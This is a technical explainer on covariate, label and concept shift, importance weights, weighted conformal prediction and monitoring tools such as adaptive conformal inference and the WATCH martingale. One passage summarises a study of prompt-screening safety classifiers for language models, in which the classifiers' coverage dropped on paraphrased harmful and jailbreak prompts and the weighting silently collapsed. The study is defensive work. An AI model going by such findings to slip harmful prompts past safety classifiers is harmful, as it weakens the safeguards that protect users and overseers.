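Tree-based models trained on building designs with windows covering up to 25% of the floor area predicted the same heating load at 40% as at 25%. Their predictions averaged 22.8 kWh/m² when the true average was 25.4, and their intervals covered 2% to 4% of the labels. Gaussian processes, which widen their intervals away from the data, did better on average, but sometimes only because the intervals were very wide. With its default settings, one covered every label in a ship-engine dataset with intervals twice as wide as the full range of the labels. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out source data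 were no more likely than chance to improve them under the hard shift.

### How many examples thin overlap requires

If the source covers the target only thinly, more source data can solve the problem. The amount needed depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target from the source, which is the average of log w(x) over target inputs. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as typical target inputs become rarer in the source.

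Suppose every target patient belongs to a group that makes up one in 1,000 source patients. Their weight is 1,000, so the divergence D is log 1,000, or about 6.9, and e^D is 1,000. This is also the number of source patients a hospital needs, on average, to find one member of the group. The same reasoning works approximately in general:

1. If log w(x) varies little over the target, most target inputs have a weight near e^D.
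2. The source density of an input is its target density divided by its weight. The region that holds most of the target therefore has a source probability of only about e^(−D).
3. A source sample much smaller than e^D will probably contain nothing from that region.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that a sample of about e^D is both necessary and sufficient under this condition. For a loss whose average square over the target is at most 1, a sample of e^(D+t) examples gives an expected error of at most

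e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > D + t/2),

where P is a probability over target inputs. With only e^(D−t) examples, even the average of the weights, which should be 1, is likely to fall well short of it.

The requirement grows quickly with the number of inputs, because the divergences of independent inputs add up. Suppose each input is normally distributed and its mean drifts by half a standard deviation, which adds 0.125 to D:

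| Independent inputs | Divergence D | Source examples needed, in order of magnitude (e^D) | Best accuracy at telling source from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3 | 79% |
| 50 | 6.25 | 500 | 96% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 99% |

The figures are rough. With 100 inputs, log w has a standard deviation of 5 over the target, so the real requirement could differ from e^D by a factor of 100 or more. The bound by Cortes and colleagues uses the second moment of the weights, which suggests a requirement of e^25, or about 70 billion. This is far larger because extremely rare inputs with huge weights dominate the second moment, even though they contribute little to the target average.

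A hospital with 1,000 source patients and 100 such inputs would fall far short of either number. In a typical sample, the exact weights would average less than 0.1 instead of 1, and one patient would account for about half the total weight.

### Lost power to flag unusual cases

Small weighted samples also make it harder to flag individual cases. Conformal anomaly detection gives each new case a p-value equal to its own share of the total weight plus the share held by calibration cases that score at least as high. The p-value therefore cannot be smaller than the new case's own share, however extreme its score. In the earlier example with nine calibration patients, an older patient's share was 18%, so no score could have made such a patient significant at the 10% level.

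The problem is worse when the analyst tests many cases at once and limits the expected proportion of false alarms. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) uses a limit of 10%. One of its datasets, of breast-cancer measurements, has 178 training cases and 92 test cases, and about five of the test cases are anomalies. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg rule can flag r cases only if their p-values are at most r × 10% / 92. Without weights, the smallest possible p-value is 1/179, so the rule flags either no cases or at least six. If each case to be flagged has twice the average calibration weight, the minimum rises to 11, more than twice the number of anomalies.

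Weighting reduced the proportion of anomalies detected in this dataset from 28% to zero. A randomised version, which multiplies the new case's share by a random number between 0 and 1, can produce p-values below the floor. Its detection rate fell from 44% to 9% with weighting, although the unweighted version had exceeded its false-alarm limit. The random number adds noise in proportion to the new case's share, so the method can miss a clear anomaly when the number drawn is large.

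Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, so apart from the anomalies there was no shift to correct. Their results therefore mostly measure the harm done by unnecessary weighting. They may also reflect a problem with estimated weights. A classifier that separates source from target inputs tends to give a large weight to a case unlike anything in the source, which raises the smallest p-value that case can get.

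Their remedy fits a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and computes p-values from its tail. This restored the detection rate to 35% on the breast-cancer data, but the p-values are valid only in the limit of large samples. On two datasets with about 1,500 and 2,200 training cases, weighting made almost no difference to any of the methods.

### How weights collapse with many inputs

The table above shows how many small shifts in high-dimensional inputs add up until source and target barely overlap, although each input on its own looks almost unchanged. High dimensionality causes a second problem even without a shift. With more input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate nearly any two groups of points, including two random halves of the same data. It then gives every source example a near-zero probability of coming from the target, and the weights become meaningless.

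Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found this when testing four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. The prediction sets could contain "harmful", "harmless" or both, and their nominal coverage was 90%. The weights came from a logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings, which represent a prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were 300 calibration prompts.

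For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated source from target perfectly, and all the calibration weights fell to the implementation's lower limit of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they corrected nothing. On paraphrased harmful prompts, all four classifiers had coverage below 40% before weighting. Weighting raised the coverage of the fourth classifier, a version of DeBERTa, from 39.5% to 78.5%, and that of the other three by at most 1.5 percentage points.

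The output showed no sign of failure. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, normally the best possible value. Coverage could even rise slightly as an artifact of the weighting. The implementation gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1, while the 300 calibration prompts had a combined weight of 30. Reaching 90% of the total weight of 31 took 27.9 of the calibration prompts' 30, so the method used the 93rd percentile of the scores instead of the 90th.

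Leong then used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On a set of real jailbreak prompts, measured coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The 69% appears to be ShieldGemma's coverage without any weights. The collapsed weights had already raised that coverage to 76.5%, so reducing the dimensions added about 13 points. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both classifiers collapsed.

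These gains are weak evidence that reweighting corrected a covariate shift. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the shift were harmful, so the label mix changed too. A prediction set containing both labels always covers the true one, and Leong did not measure how many sets contained both. Leong also measured coverage again after the reduction for only one of the three kinds of shift. The evidence that the weights collapsed is stronger, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

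A control experiment supports the explanation for one of the classifiers. Leong randomly split embeddings from a single distribution into a false source and a false target. The regression classified 94% of its own training data correctly but was no better than chance on held-out data. The lower limit was reached by 30% of the weights, and by none when the embeddings had eight dimensions. The collapse was only partial in this control, so a difference between the distributions probably also contributed under the real shifts. Leong did not run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma.

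### The cost of irrelevant inputs

Even exact weights become noisier when they reflect shifts in inputs unrelated to the label. Suppose that, besides the change in age mix, the hospital's new patients arrive on different days of the week, and that the day is independent of both age and disease. Weighting by age alone leaves an effective sample size of 64%. If the weights for the day had the same spread, weighting by both would reduce it to 41% without improving accuracy.

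Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, prove how weighting by irrelevant inputs affects a fitted predictor in a simple model. The source inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only one of them affects the label, and the target tilts each input's density to 1 + τ(2x − 1). The predictor is deliberately crude and gives every example the same probability. In large samples, weighting by all inputs multiplies the expected excess risk by 1 + τ²/3 for each irrelevant input, compared with weighting by the relevant input alone. This factor is the second moment of that irrelevant input's weights. With τ = 0.5, one irrelevant input raises the expected excess risk by about 8%, and 20 multiply it by about five.

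In this model, if the input relevant to the label has shifted, the unweighted predictor keeps a positive excess risk however much data it has. The best option is to weight only by that input.

### Clipping, reducing and abstaining

The simplest remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which caps them at some limit B. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of source patients and 3% of target patients. Patients in the group get a weight of 30 and everyone else gets about 0.97, so the effective sample size is 54% of the actual sample size. Capping the weights at 10 raises this to 92%, but the group then counts for only about a third of what it should.

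Wang and Goel measure the resulting bias as the source average of the weight above the cap. This equals 1 minus the average clipped weight, so the hospital can estimate it without knowing the true weights. In the example, the bias is 0.001 × (30 − 10) = 0.02. The bound by Lei and Candès then implies that coverage falls by at most two percentage points. A hospital that wants 90% coverage can therefore aim for 92%, plus a margin for errors in the estimated weights.

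Analysts usually estimate the weights first and cap them afterwards. Wang and Goel instead apply the cap during the least-squares fit, so that a few target examples in a region where the source has none cannot distort the estimate. The number of examples they need then depends on the cap rather than on the moments of the true density ratio. One term in the required number of source inputs grows as the fourth power of the cap, so a high cap still requires many source inputs. The fit is also harder to compute, because capping turns a convex problem into a non-convex one. Cross-validation is unreliable for choosing the cap when large weights make the validation score noisy.

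The higher target makes the prediction sets larger for everyone but protects only average coverage. In the example, the sets could still miss the label for most of the rare group. Limits on the weights can also hide a failure, as the lower limit did in Leong's experiment.

**Weighting in a smaller space.** Jiao and colleagues train a neural network on source labels to compress the inputs into a few features, estimate the density ratio of those features, and then fit a weighted predictor on them. The new weight for each feature value is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with that value. This removes variation in the weights that is unrelated to the label.

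In theory, reducing the inputs to a few features can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With p inputs, a density ratio of smoothness β and a sample of size n, the bound on the excess risk shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+p)), up to logarithmic factors. If d features suffice and are equally well behaved, d replaces p. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 130 million times as much data for 50 inputs, but about 11 times as much for three features. These are upper bounds, so real methods may need less data than the 50-input figure suggests.

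The features must retain everything in the inputs that is relevant to the label. Suppose they keep blood results but lose age, and older patients have a higher risk at the same blood results. As the population ages, the risk for given features would change. The compression would then have turned a covariate shift into a concept shift, which weighting cannot correct. Principal component analysis is particularly prone to this problem because it chooses directions without using the labels. Learning features from labels avoids the problem but uses up some of the labelled data.

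In experiments on six datasets, the method was more accurate than three variants that each omitted one of its parts. On one synthetic dataset, its accuracy was 91.1%, against 84.8% for the same kind of features without weights and 81.6% for those features with weights estimated from the original inputs. The last two figures suggest that weights that reflect irrelevant variation can be worse than no weights. With networks pretrained on a large image collection, however, the method did worse than every alternative on three of four targets. On one of them, its accuracy was 85.9%, against 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation. The experiments also used weights softened by an exponent below 1, which the method's theory does not cover.

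**Abstaining.** The user can treat an infinite interval from weighted conformal prediction as a refusal to predict. Under the soft shift, this worked well for Lawal and colleagues. On the six datasets where the shift had a simple known form, weighting raised coverage from 91% to 95% on average and from 83% to 92% in the worst subgroup, counting only the points with a finite interval. The cost was the number of points left without one:

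| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample size | Soft shift: abstained | Hard shift: effective sample size | Hard shift: abstained | Hard shift: coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Ship engine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | – |
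| Jet engine, new fault | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor, winter | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under the soft shift, abstention was common only where the effective sample size was small. More accurate weights would not have reduced abstention. The method abstained on 28% of points with the exact weights, which Lawal and colleagues could compute for the six datasets, and on 26% with estimated weights.

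Abstaining on nearly every input is the right response when there is no overlap, but the operator then needs another source of predictions. The few predictions still made may also be unreliable. On the concrete data, the classifier gave moderate weights to about 3% of the new inputs, although all of them lay outside the source's range, and the resulting intervals covered only 67% of the labels.

### Checks before trusting the weights

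The quickest check is to average the unscaled weights over the source data, which should give about 1. In Leong's experiment, the collapsed weights averaged 0.1, so this check would have detected the collapse. It is useless for methods such as KLIEP that force the average to be 1. It also cannot distinguish missing overlap from thin overlap, because when overlap is thin, even exact weights usually average less than 1 in a small sample.

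The analyst can also test the source-versus-target classifier on held-out inputs. If it is accurate on its training data but no better than chance on held-out data, it has memorised the sample. If it is accurate on both, the distributions are far apart, though the inputs that separate them may not matter for the label. Another check is to run the whole procedure on two random halves of the source, where all the weights should be close to 1. Passing this check shows only that the estimator produces no false shift when the distributions match, and it may still fail on a real shift.

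Comparing the weighted source averages of the inputs with the target averages tests the weights more directly. This check would also catch a collapse to equal weights, which would leave the source averages unchanged. But weights that match a few averages can still be wrong.

The effective sample size needs the most careful interpretation. A value near the maximum can mean either that there is hardly any shift or that the weights have collapsed to nearly equal values. It is never below 1, so it can greatly overstate the information in a sample that contains none of the inputs that matter. It also counts repeated records of one patient as separate examples. In the jet-engine data, calibrating on individual records instead of whole engines reduced coverage on unseen engines by up to six percentage points, even without a shift. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend tracking the largest weight's share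 of the total, because the estimated variance of a weighted average can be low even when the sample is far too small. That share also fails to detect collapsed weights, because it is smallest when all weights are equal.

Neither number accounts for the new inputs themselves. On the concrete data, the effective sample size was 60 under the hard shift and only 38 under the soft one, even though the hard shift had moved the new inputs completely out of range. A hospital should therefore also compute each new patient's own share of the total weight and count how often that share exceeds the permitted miss rate, which is 10% for 90% intervals. This count detects most failures of overlap, but it relies on the classifier giving large weights to distant inputs, and the classifier did not do so for 3% of the concrete data.

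Because these checks use only inputs, they cannot detect a concept shift. When the jet engines developed a type of fault absent from the source, the effective sample size was 367, slightly higher than the 344 measured with no shift.

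## How adaptation can hide a failing model

A model's error can double while its importance weights pass every check. Because weighting is meant to make old data resemble new data, it can also remove the only visible sign of trouble, which is the difference between them. Methods that use new labels can detect the rise in error, but they can also keep average coverage on target while the prediction sets become useless.

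### Why input weights miss concept shift

In the age example, half the target patients are older. The model errs on 5% of younger and 20% of older source patients, so the reweighted error estimate is 12.5%. Suppose doctors then start treating older patients differently, and the model's error among them rises to 40%. The true target error is now 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%, but the estimate stays at 12.5%.

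The error estimate uses no target labels, so it is the same for every target population with the same input distribution, even when the model's true error differs. Adding more unlabelled patients gives a more precise estimate of the age mix, but it doesn't correct the error estimate and only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong number. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting model degradation.

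Comparing the inputs before weighting would show that the share of older patients had risen from 20% to 50%, which might prompt someone to look at recent outcomes. Weighting makes the training and current age distributions match exactly, so the comparison no longer shows the shift. Refitting the model on the weighted data does not help, because the labels still reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes.

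Weighted prediction sets fail in the same way. Suppose they cover 96% of younger patients and 84% of older ones, which gives the intended 90% on a target population split evenly between the two. If misses among older patients double, coverage falls to 82%, but the estimate from the weighted calibration data stays at 90%.

### Label shift treated as covariate shift

As in the pneumonia example, treating label shift as covariate shift can greatly understate how common a disease has become. Suppose a disease rises from 10% to 30% of patients, and its only recorded symptom occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 38%. An analyst who assumes covariate shift gives a weight of 0.38 / 0.26 = 1.46 to source patients with the symptom and 0.62 / 0.74 = 0.84 to those without it. The prevalence in the weighted data is about 13%, compared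 with the actual 30%.

An analyst who assumes label shift would solve 0.38 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) for the prevalence p and get 30%, the correct answer. Both start from the same inputs:

| | Source | Target, assuming covariate shift | Target, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the symptom | 26% | 38% | 38% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| Risk with the symptom | 31% | 31% | 63% |
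| Risk without the symptom | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Both assumptions reproduce the new symptom rate exactly, so the inputs give no reason to prefer either. The covariate shift estimate also stays low however many patients are sick. If all of them were, 80% would have the symptom, but the estimated prevalence would be only 25%.

The mistake also affects decisions. On the source, even patients with the symptom are more likely to be healthy than sick, so the most accurate rule is to call everyone healthy. Its error is 10% on the source and 30% on the target, but the reweighted estimate of the target error is only about 13%. Refitting with the symptom weights leaves the rule unchanged, because they don't change the probability of sickness among patients with or without the symptom. The correct weights, 3 for the sick and 0.78 for the healthy, would produce a rule that calls patients with the symptom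 sick and has an error of 20% on the target.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which compares models on 15 classification tasks from areas such as health care and finance, reports that the loss of accuracy on the target data is strongly related to the shift in the label distribution. This doesn't show that the label shift assumption held in those tasks, since label frequencies also change under other kinds of shift.

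### Variables missing from the record

The model's error among older patients could double without any change in the disease or its treatment. Suppose the model does badly on frail patients, the hospital does not record frailty, and more of the new patients are frail:

| Patients | Share of source | Share of target | Error | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 50% | 5% | 0.625 |
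| Older, not frail | 16% | 20% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Older, frail | 4% | 30% | 60% | 7.5 |

Among older patients, the share who are frail rises from 20% to 60%, which raises their average error from 20% to 40%. The error for patients of a given age and frailty has not changed. If staff recorded frailty, this would be a covariate shift, and the weights in the last column would give the correct error of 22.5%. Those weights are larger, however, and would reduce the effective sample size from 64% to 36% of the sample. Without a record of frailty, the change is a concept shift.

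In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used census data to train a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. They then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. A new model, also trained on West Virginia but with education included, reached 70% in Maryland.

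A similar remedy worked in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). An income model's accuracy dropped by 10.3 percentage points when it was moved from California to Puerto Rico. Adding a census variable on how well people speak English reduced the drop to 2.1 points. Choosing that variable required knowledge of the two places.

The missing variable may also describe the measurement process rather than the patient. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a sepsis model used at a new hospital with a different measurement process, where the relation between recorded vital signs and sepsis no longer holds.

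### When the model's decisions change its inputs

A deployed model can itself cause the drift. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang et al., 2022) studies cases such as protein design, in which researchers fit a model to measured molecules and use it to propose new ones. Under this kind of drift, called feedback covariate shift, the new inputs depend on the training data, but the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed.

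Choosing the inputs with the highest predictions tends to select inputs whose predictions are too high. Suppose ten candidate proteins are equally good, and the model's predictions have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten predictions will be too high by about 1.5 on average.

Feedback also invalidates the proof behind weighted conformal prediction, because the proof treats the target frequency t(x) as fixed. Under feedback, exchanging the new record for an old one changes the training data, and therefore the model and the inputs it proposes. Each record's weight must therefore use the frequency with which the algorithm would have proposed that record's input after training on all the other records. This can require refitting the model for every record and every candidate label of the new input. According to *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), the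 resulting prediction sets depend on the design algorithm as well as the model, and they grow as the designs move further from the training data.

For a single round, ordinary density ratios are enough if the model's training data are separate from the calibration set, because the model's choices then do not depend on the calibration labels. The dependence returns if the user calibrates on cases that the model chose and then uses the results to guide the model's next choices.

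*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the theory to such sequences, showing that a conformal guarantee is available in principle for any joint distribution of the data. In the general case, the calculation must compare every order in which the records could have arrived, which is about 3.6 million orders for ten records. The paper therefore derives practical algorithms for particular cases, including active learning. These algorithms rely on knowing how the system selects its inputs, so they do not protect against an unknown concept shift.

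Decisions can change labels too. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating, and an alert leads doctors to give a treatment that halves it. Patients with the same inputs now have a 20% risk. The model has caused a concept shift, which density ratios cannot correct. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes without recording the treatment, the new model might stop flagging the patients who benefited from the alert.

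### Adjusting prediction sets from observed errors

Labels from the target do reveal concept shift. Adaptive conformal inference uses them to adjust the size of prediction sets, without estimating density ratios. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed nominal miss rate α with a rate α_t that changes after every patient:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

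Here err_t is 1 if the set for patient t missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to make the next set larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee has a short proof:

1. If α_t falls below 0, the next set contains every label. It cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
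2. Adding up the updates over T patients, the total change in α_t equals γT times the difference between α and the average miss rate.
3. Step 1 limits that total change, so the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α_t starts at 10%, the limit is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, so it holds under any mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

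Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, aiming for 90% coverage. They show results for four of 12 stocks, selected because a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. On one of them, the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. The adaptive version also maintained its coverage on simulated election-night forecasts in which counties reported from east to west.

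However, the proof does not depend on how good the model is. Suppose the model fails so badly that every new score exceeds the largest calibration score, and the hospital keeps its old calibration set. Every finite set then misses, and α_t falls until it is below 0. The method then repeats a cycle of one finite set that misses, followed by nine sets that contain every label. Average coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%, even though every informative set is wrong.

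The hospital can prevent this cycle by recalibrating on recent scores, as Gibbs and Candès did for the stocks. The sets then grow with the model's errors. If blood pressure intervals widen from ±10 units to ±40, they may still cover 90% of patients, and a chart of coverage would show nothing unusual. An operator therefore needs to track the size of the sets and α_t as well as coverage.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in a subgroup, as it can with weighted prediction sets. In a stream with 20% older patients, coverage of 97.5% for younger patients and 60% for older ones averages 90%. Older patients then account for 80% of the misses, but the long-run average does not show a problem. The decline can be concentrated in groups that nobody thought to check. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for such groups. On a model predicting health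 insurance across US states, the method found a large decay among people who were unemployed or whose parents were not in the labour force.

Coverage can also be uneven over time. Gibbs and Candès model an environment that moves between hidden states, and the miss rate may stay off target in some of them. These swings depend heavily on the score. Local coverage swung much further from 90% when they scored by the absolute error of the volatility forecast instead of its relative error. They also bound how far the miss rate typically deviates from its target at a single step. Even with accurate quantiles and the best step size, the bound allows a typical deviation of about 12 percentage points if the correct nominal level moves by one point every 100 patients. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than those that assume a limited departure from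 identically distributed data.

The basic method also needs a label after every prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels and large batches to future work. A hospital that predicts death within 30 days and sees 100 patients a day would make about 3,000 predictions before it could check all of its first day's predictions.

### How often real shifts are concept shifts

If concept shifts were rare, their invisibility to input weights would matter little. Cai and colleagues provide a way to measure their contribution, using a labelled sample from the target that may be too small to train a new model. They split the rise in error between source and target as follows:

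1. Define a shared population of inputs that are common in both, with a density proportional to s(x)t(x) / (s(x) + t(x)).
2. Keep the source's labels given inputs and move from the source inputs to the shared ones. The change in error counts as covariate shift.
3. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the target's labels. This change counts as concept shift.
4. Keep the target's labels and move from the shared inputs to the target inputs. This change again counts as covariate shift.

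In the age example with doubled error, 68% of the shared population is younger. The error rises by 14.5 points, of which steps 2 to 4 contribute 1.8, 6.3 and 6.4. The decomposition attributes 44% of the rise to concept shift. The change in age mix alone would have raised the error by only 4.5 points, so the other 10 points, or 69% of the rise, would not have occurred without the doubling. The two percentages differ because step 4 uses the target's higher error for older patients. The share attributed to concept shift therefore depends partly on convention, although Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions did not depend much on the choice of shared population.

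The method correctly identified a case suited to reweighting. When people aged 25 or under were overrepresented in the training data, it attributed most of the loss to covariate shift, and a weighted model raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

On satellite images, adaptation with DANN, a network that learns features common to source and target, did not improve accuracy on the target compared with ordinary training. It reduced the loss from shifts in the features but increased the loss from changes in the labels given those features. A monitor that tracked only the features would have recorded an improvement.

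Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to tabular data, mostly moving models between places:

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
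| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

They constructed the last shift themselves to study a strong covariate shift. Among source-target pairs with a drop of more than eight points, they give the share due mainly to concept shift as 80% in one passage and 87.2% in another. They also give 169 as both the total number of pairs in their main settings and the number with a large drop. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but by either figure concept shift is the main cause in most of these pairs.

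The row for 2010 to 2017 is the most relevant to gradual drift. It was the only natural shift in the study where covariate shift was prominent. A hospital whose patients change over several years may be closer to this case than to a move from California to Puerto Rico. Still, one dataset over seven years is weak evidence that drift over time is usually safe to reweight.

The type of data matters too. Liu and colleagues suggest that tabular records often omit variables that affect the label, while an image or a text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation. A medical image whose label is a later outcome, such as survival, is presumably more like tabular data in this respect.

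The TableShift comparison found a linear trend between source and target accuracy, but Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation where concept shift dominated. TableShift's emphasis on label frequencies is easier to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' findings, because the decomposition they used would usually count at least part of a label shift as concept shift.

Recent attempts to classify real shifts have not settled which kind does harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classes four of eight business prediction tasks as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. Accuracy rose on all four mixed tasks, and the only substantial fall, of 8.7 points, was on a task classed as mainly covariate shift.

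Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, offer stronger evidence from social science. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, in which different laboratories repeated the same experiments, and tried to predict each site's result from another's. Prediction intervals that corrected for differences in participants' recorded characteristics still fell short of their nominal coverage, so covariate shift did not fully explain the differences between sites, even under deliberately similar conditions. On a standardised scale, however, the shift in outcomes that remained after this correction was often smaller than the covariate shift.

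Limited overlap makes any such count harder to interpret. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that concept shift is undefined for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions, because there is no second label distribution to compare. They instead match source inputs to mostly nearby target inputs and average the differences between their label distributions. Users can estimate this average, but it no longer isolates concept shift in the strict sense. If all source patients are 60, all target patients are 70, and risk rises by one percentage point with each year of age, the measure is 10 points even though the relation between age and risk has not changed.

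### Widening sets for a limited violation

Defenders of reweighting can reply that covariate shift need not hold exactly. In a sensitivity analysis, the user assumes the relation between inputs and labels has changed by at most a stated amount, and makes the sets large enough for the worst case within that limit.

The simplest version assumes that, at any input, no label is more than Γ times as likely in the target as in the source. Each kind of miss is then at most Γ times as frequent in the target as in the weighted source data. With Γ = 2, a hospital that wants 90% coverage should aim for 95%, because a 5% miss rate can at most double to 10%.

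Another version limits the total variation distance. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that this also limits the loss of coverage. Gibbs and Candès describe a third approach, by Cauchois and co-authors, which gives valid sets as long as the target stays within a fixed f-divergence of the source. The f-divergences are a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

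The choice of measure makes a large difference. Take the doubled error among older patients, and assume exact weights for age, a large calibration set and the same error rate at every input within an age group. To guarantee 90% coverage against any change of the same size, the hospital would need:

| Measure of the violation | Size in the example | Required nominal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of label probabilities | 2 | 95% |
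| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.05 | 97% |
| Total variation distance | 10 points | 100% |

Under the total variation limit, the hospital can guarantee 90% coverage only with sets that contain every label, because a change of 10 percentage points could fall entirely on labels outside the sets, however rare those labels were in the source data. The other two measures limit how much more common a rare label can become. If errors are normally distributed, 95% intervals are 19% wider than 90% intervals, and 97% intervals are 32% wider.

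Each of these guarantees holds only if the true shift is within the limit the user chooses, and that limit cannot be determined from unlabelled inputs. If the hospital plans for Γ = 2 and the true value is 4, coverage could fall to 80%. A modest number of target labels can show whether a limit is plausible. In the age example, labels for 100 random target patients would give an error estimate with a standard error of about four points, compared with the 10-point gap between the true error and the reweighted estimate. Later tests of loss extend this idea to continuous monitoring.

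Jin and colleagues propose basing the limit on the covariate shift, since the shift in outcomes was often smaller in their data. Their intervals kept valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case ones. They caution that this pattern may not hold unless the sites differ in many small, accidental ways, and they give a change in recruitment strategy as a counterexample. A new clinic that refers sicker patients could be such a change. If a new treatment alters outcomes while the mix of patients stays the same, the measured covariate shift is close to zero, and a limit based on it would leave the sets almost as narrow as before.

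## Adapting and monitoring at once: weighted conformal martingales

A hospital that reweights from inputs alone can still check the result against labels once they arrive. *WATCH*, by Prinster, Han, Liu and Saria, does both by adding weights to an existing monitoring tool, the conformal test martingale. The method re-estimates the importance weights as patients come in, adjusts the prediction sets, and raises an alarm if the model's errors are no longer consistent with the reweighted calibration data.

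### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

Conformal test martingales test whether data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the records is equally likely. Independent records from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable. As in anomaly detection, each new record gets a randomised p-value, which is the share of scores larger than the new one plus a random fraction of the share equal to it, counting the new score itself. If nine calibration patients have scores from 1 to 9 and a new patient scores 8.5, one of the ten scores is larger, so the p-value is drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.2. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values suggests that the model's errors have grown.

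An imaginary bettor turns the p-values into a running measure of evidence. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. In WATCH, each p-value p multiplies the wealth by

1 + e(p − 0.5),

where the bettor chooses e in advance from −1, 0 and 1. Choosing −1 is a bet on small p-values, 1 is a bet on large ones, and 0 is no bet. Uniform p-values average 0.5, so the factor averages 1 whatever the choice. The running product is therefore a test martingale, a measure of evidence that cannot grow on average if the tested assumption holds.

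With e = −1 and p-values fixed at 0.05, every factor is 1.45. The wealth is 86 after twelve observations and 125 after thirteen. No factor can exceed 1.5, so the wealth cannot pass 100 in fewer than twelve observations, however drastic the shift.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching c, which happens with probability q. The average final wealth is then at least qc, but in a fair game it is at most 1, so q is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the hospital monitors and however often it looks. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

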